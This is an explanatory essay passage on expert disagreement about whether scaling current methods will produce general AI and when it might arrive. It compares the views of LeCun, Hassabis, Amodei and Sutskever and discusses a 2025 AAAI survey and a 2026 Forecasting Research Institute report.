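Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, wants AI to learn how the physical world works by predicting video and other sensory data. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as a large language model gets from text. This is partly an argument for more data of another kind, so it doesn't entirely reject scale. But children born blind learn to talk and reason too, which suggests that the amount of visual data isn't what matters most. In 2024, LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years,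 if not a decade.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants to push scaling as far as possible but thinks general AI may also need one or two major breakthroughs. He names continual learning and better long-term planning among the gaps. In January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of general AI by the end of the decade.

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, is closest to the view that scale is enough. He told Patel in February 2026 that a few ingredients matter most, including compute, data and a training goal that scales, and that reasoning training follows the same pattern as pretraining. He thought long inputs might make it unnecessary for models to learn on the job, and that researchers might soon find a way for models to do so anyway.

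| | Is scaling current methods enough? | When might general AI arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Probably, if reasoning training counts as scaling | 90% within ten years, and perhaps in one to three |
| Hassabis | Perhaps not; one or two breakthroughs may be needed | 50% by 2030 |
| LeCun | No | Several years to a decade (2024) |
| Sutskever | No | 5 to 20 years |

These people use different definitions, and all of them run or advise organisations that would benefit if they were right. But the table shows that someone can doubt scaling and still expect general AI soon. LeCun and Sutskever think scaling alone is not enough, yet their dates overlap with Hassabis's because they expect researchers to find what is missing.

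People who cite surveys often confuse how general AI might be built with when it will arrive. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. A respondent could have given that answer and still expected general AI within ten years.

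The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median 80% chance that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) in 2047. Together, the 80% chance and the 2050 date imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which AI falls short could delay the date by years. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

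Much of the disagreement about dates is about how long it takes to find a missing adaptation, and there are few cases to learn from. OpenAI released an early version of o1, which used reasoning training, 18 months after GPT-4. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have no general solution. Neither case is representative, because we remember reasoning training for its success, and for most of those decades few people had a strong practical reason to solve forgetting, though the largest AI companies now do.
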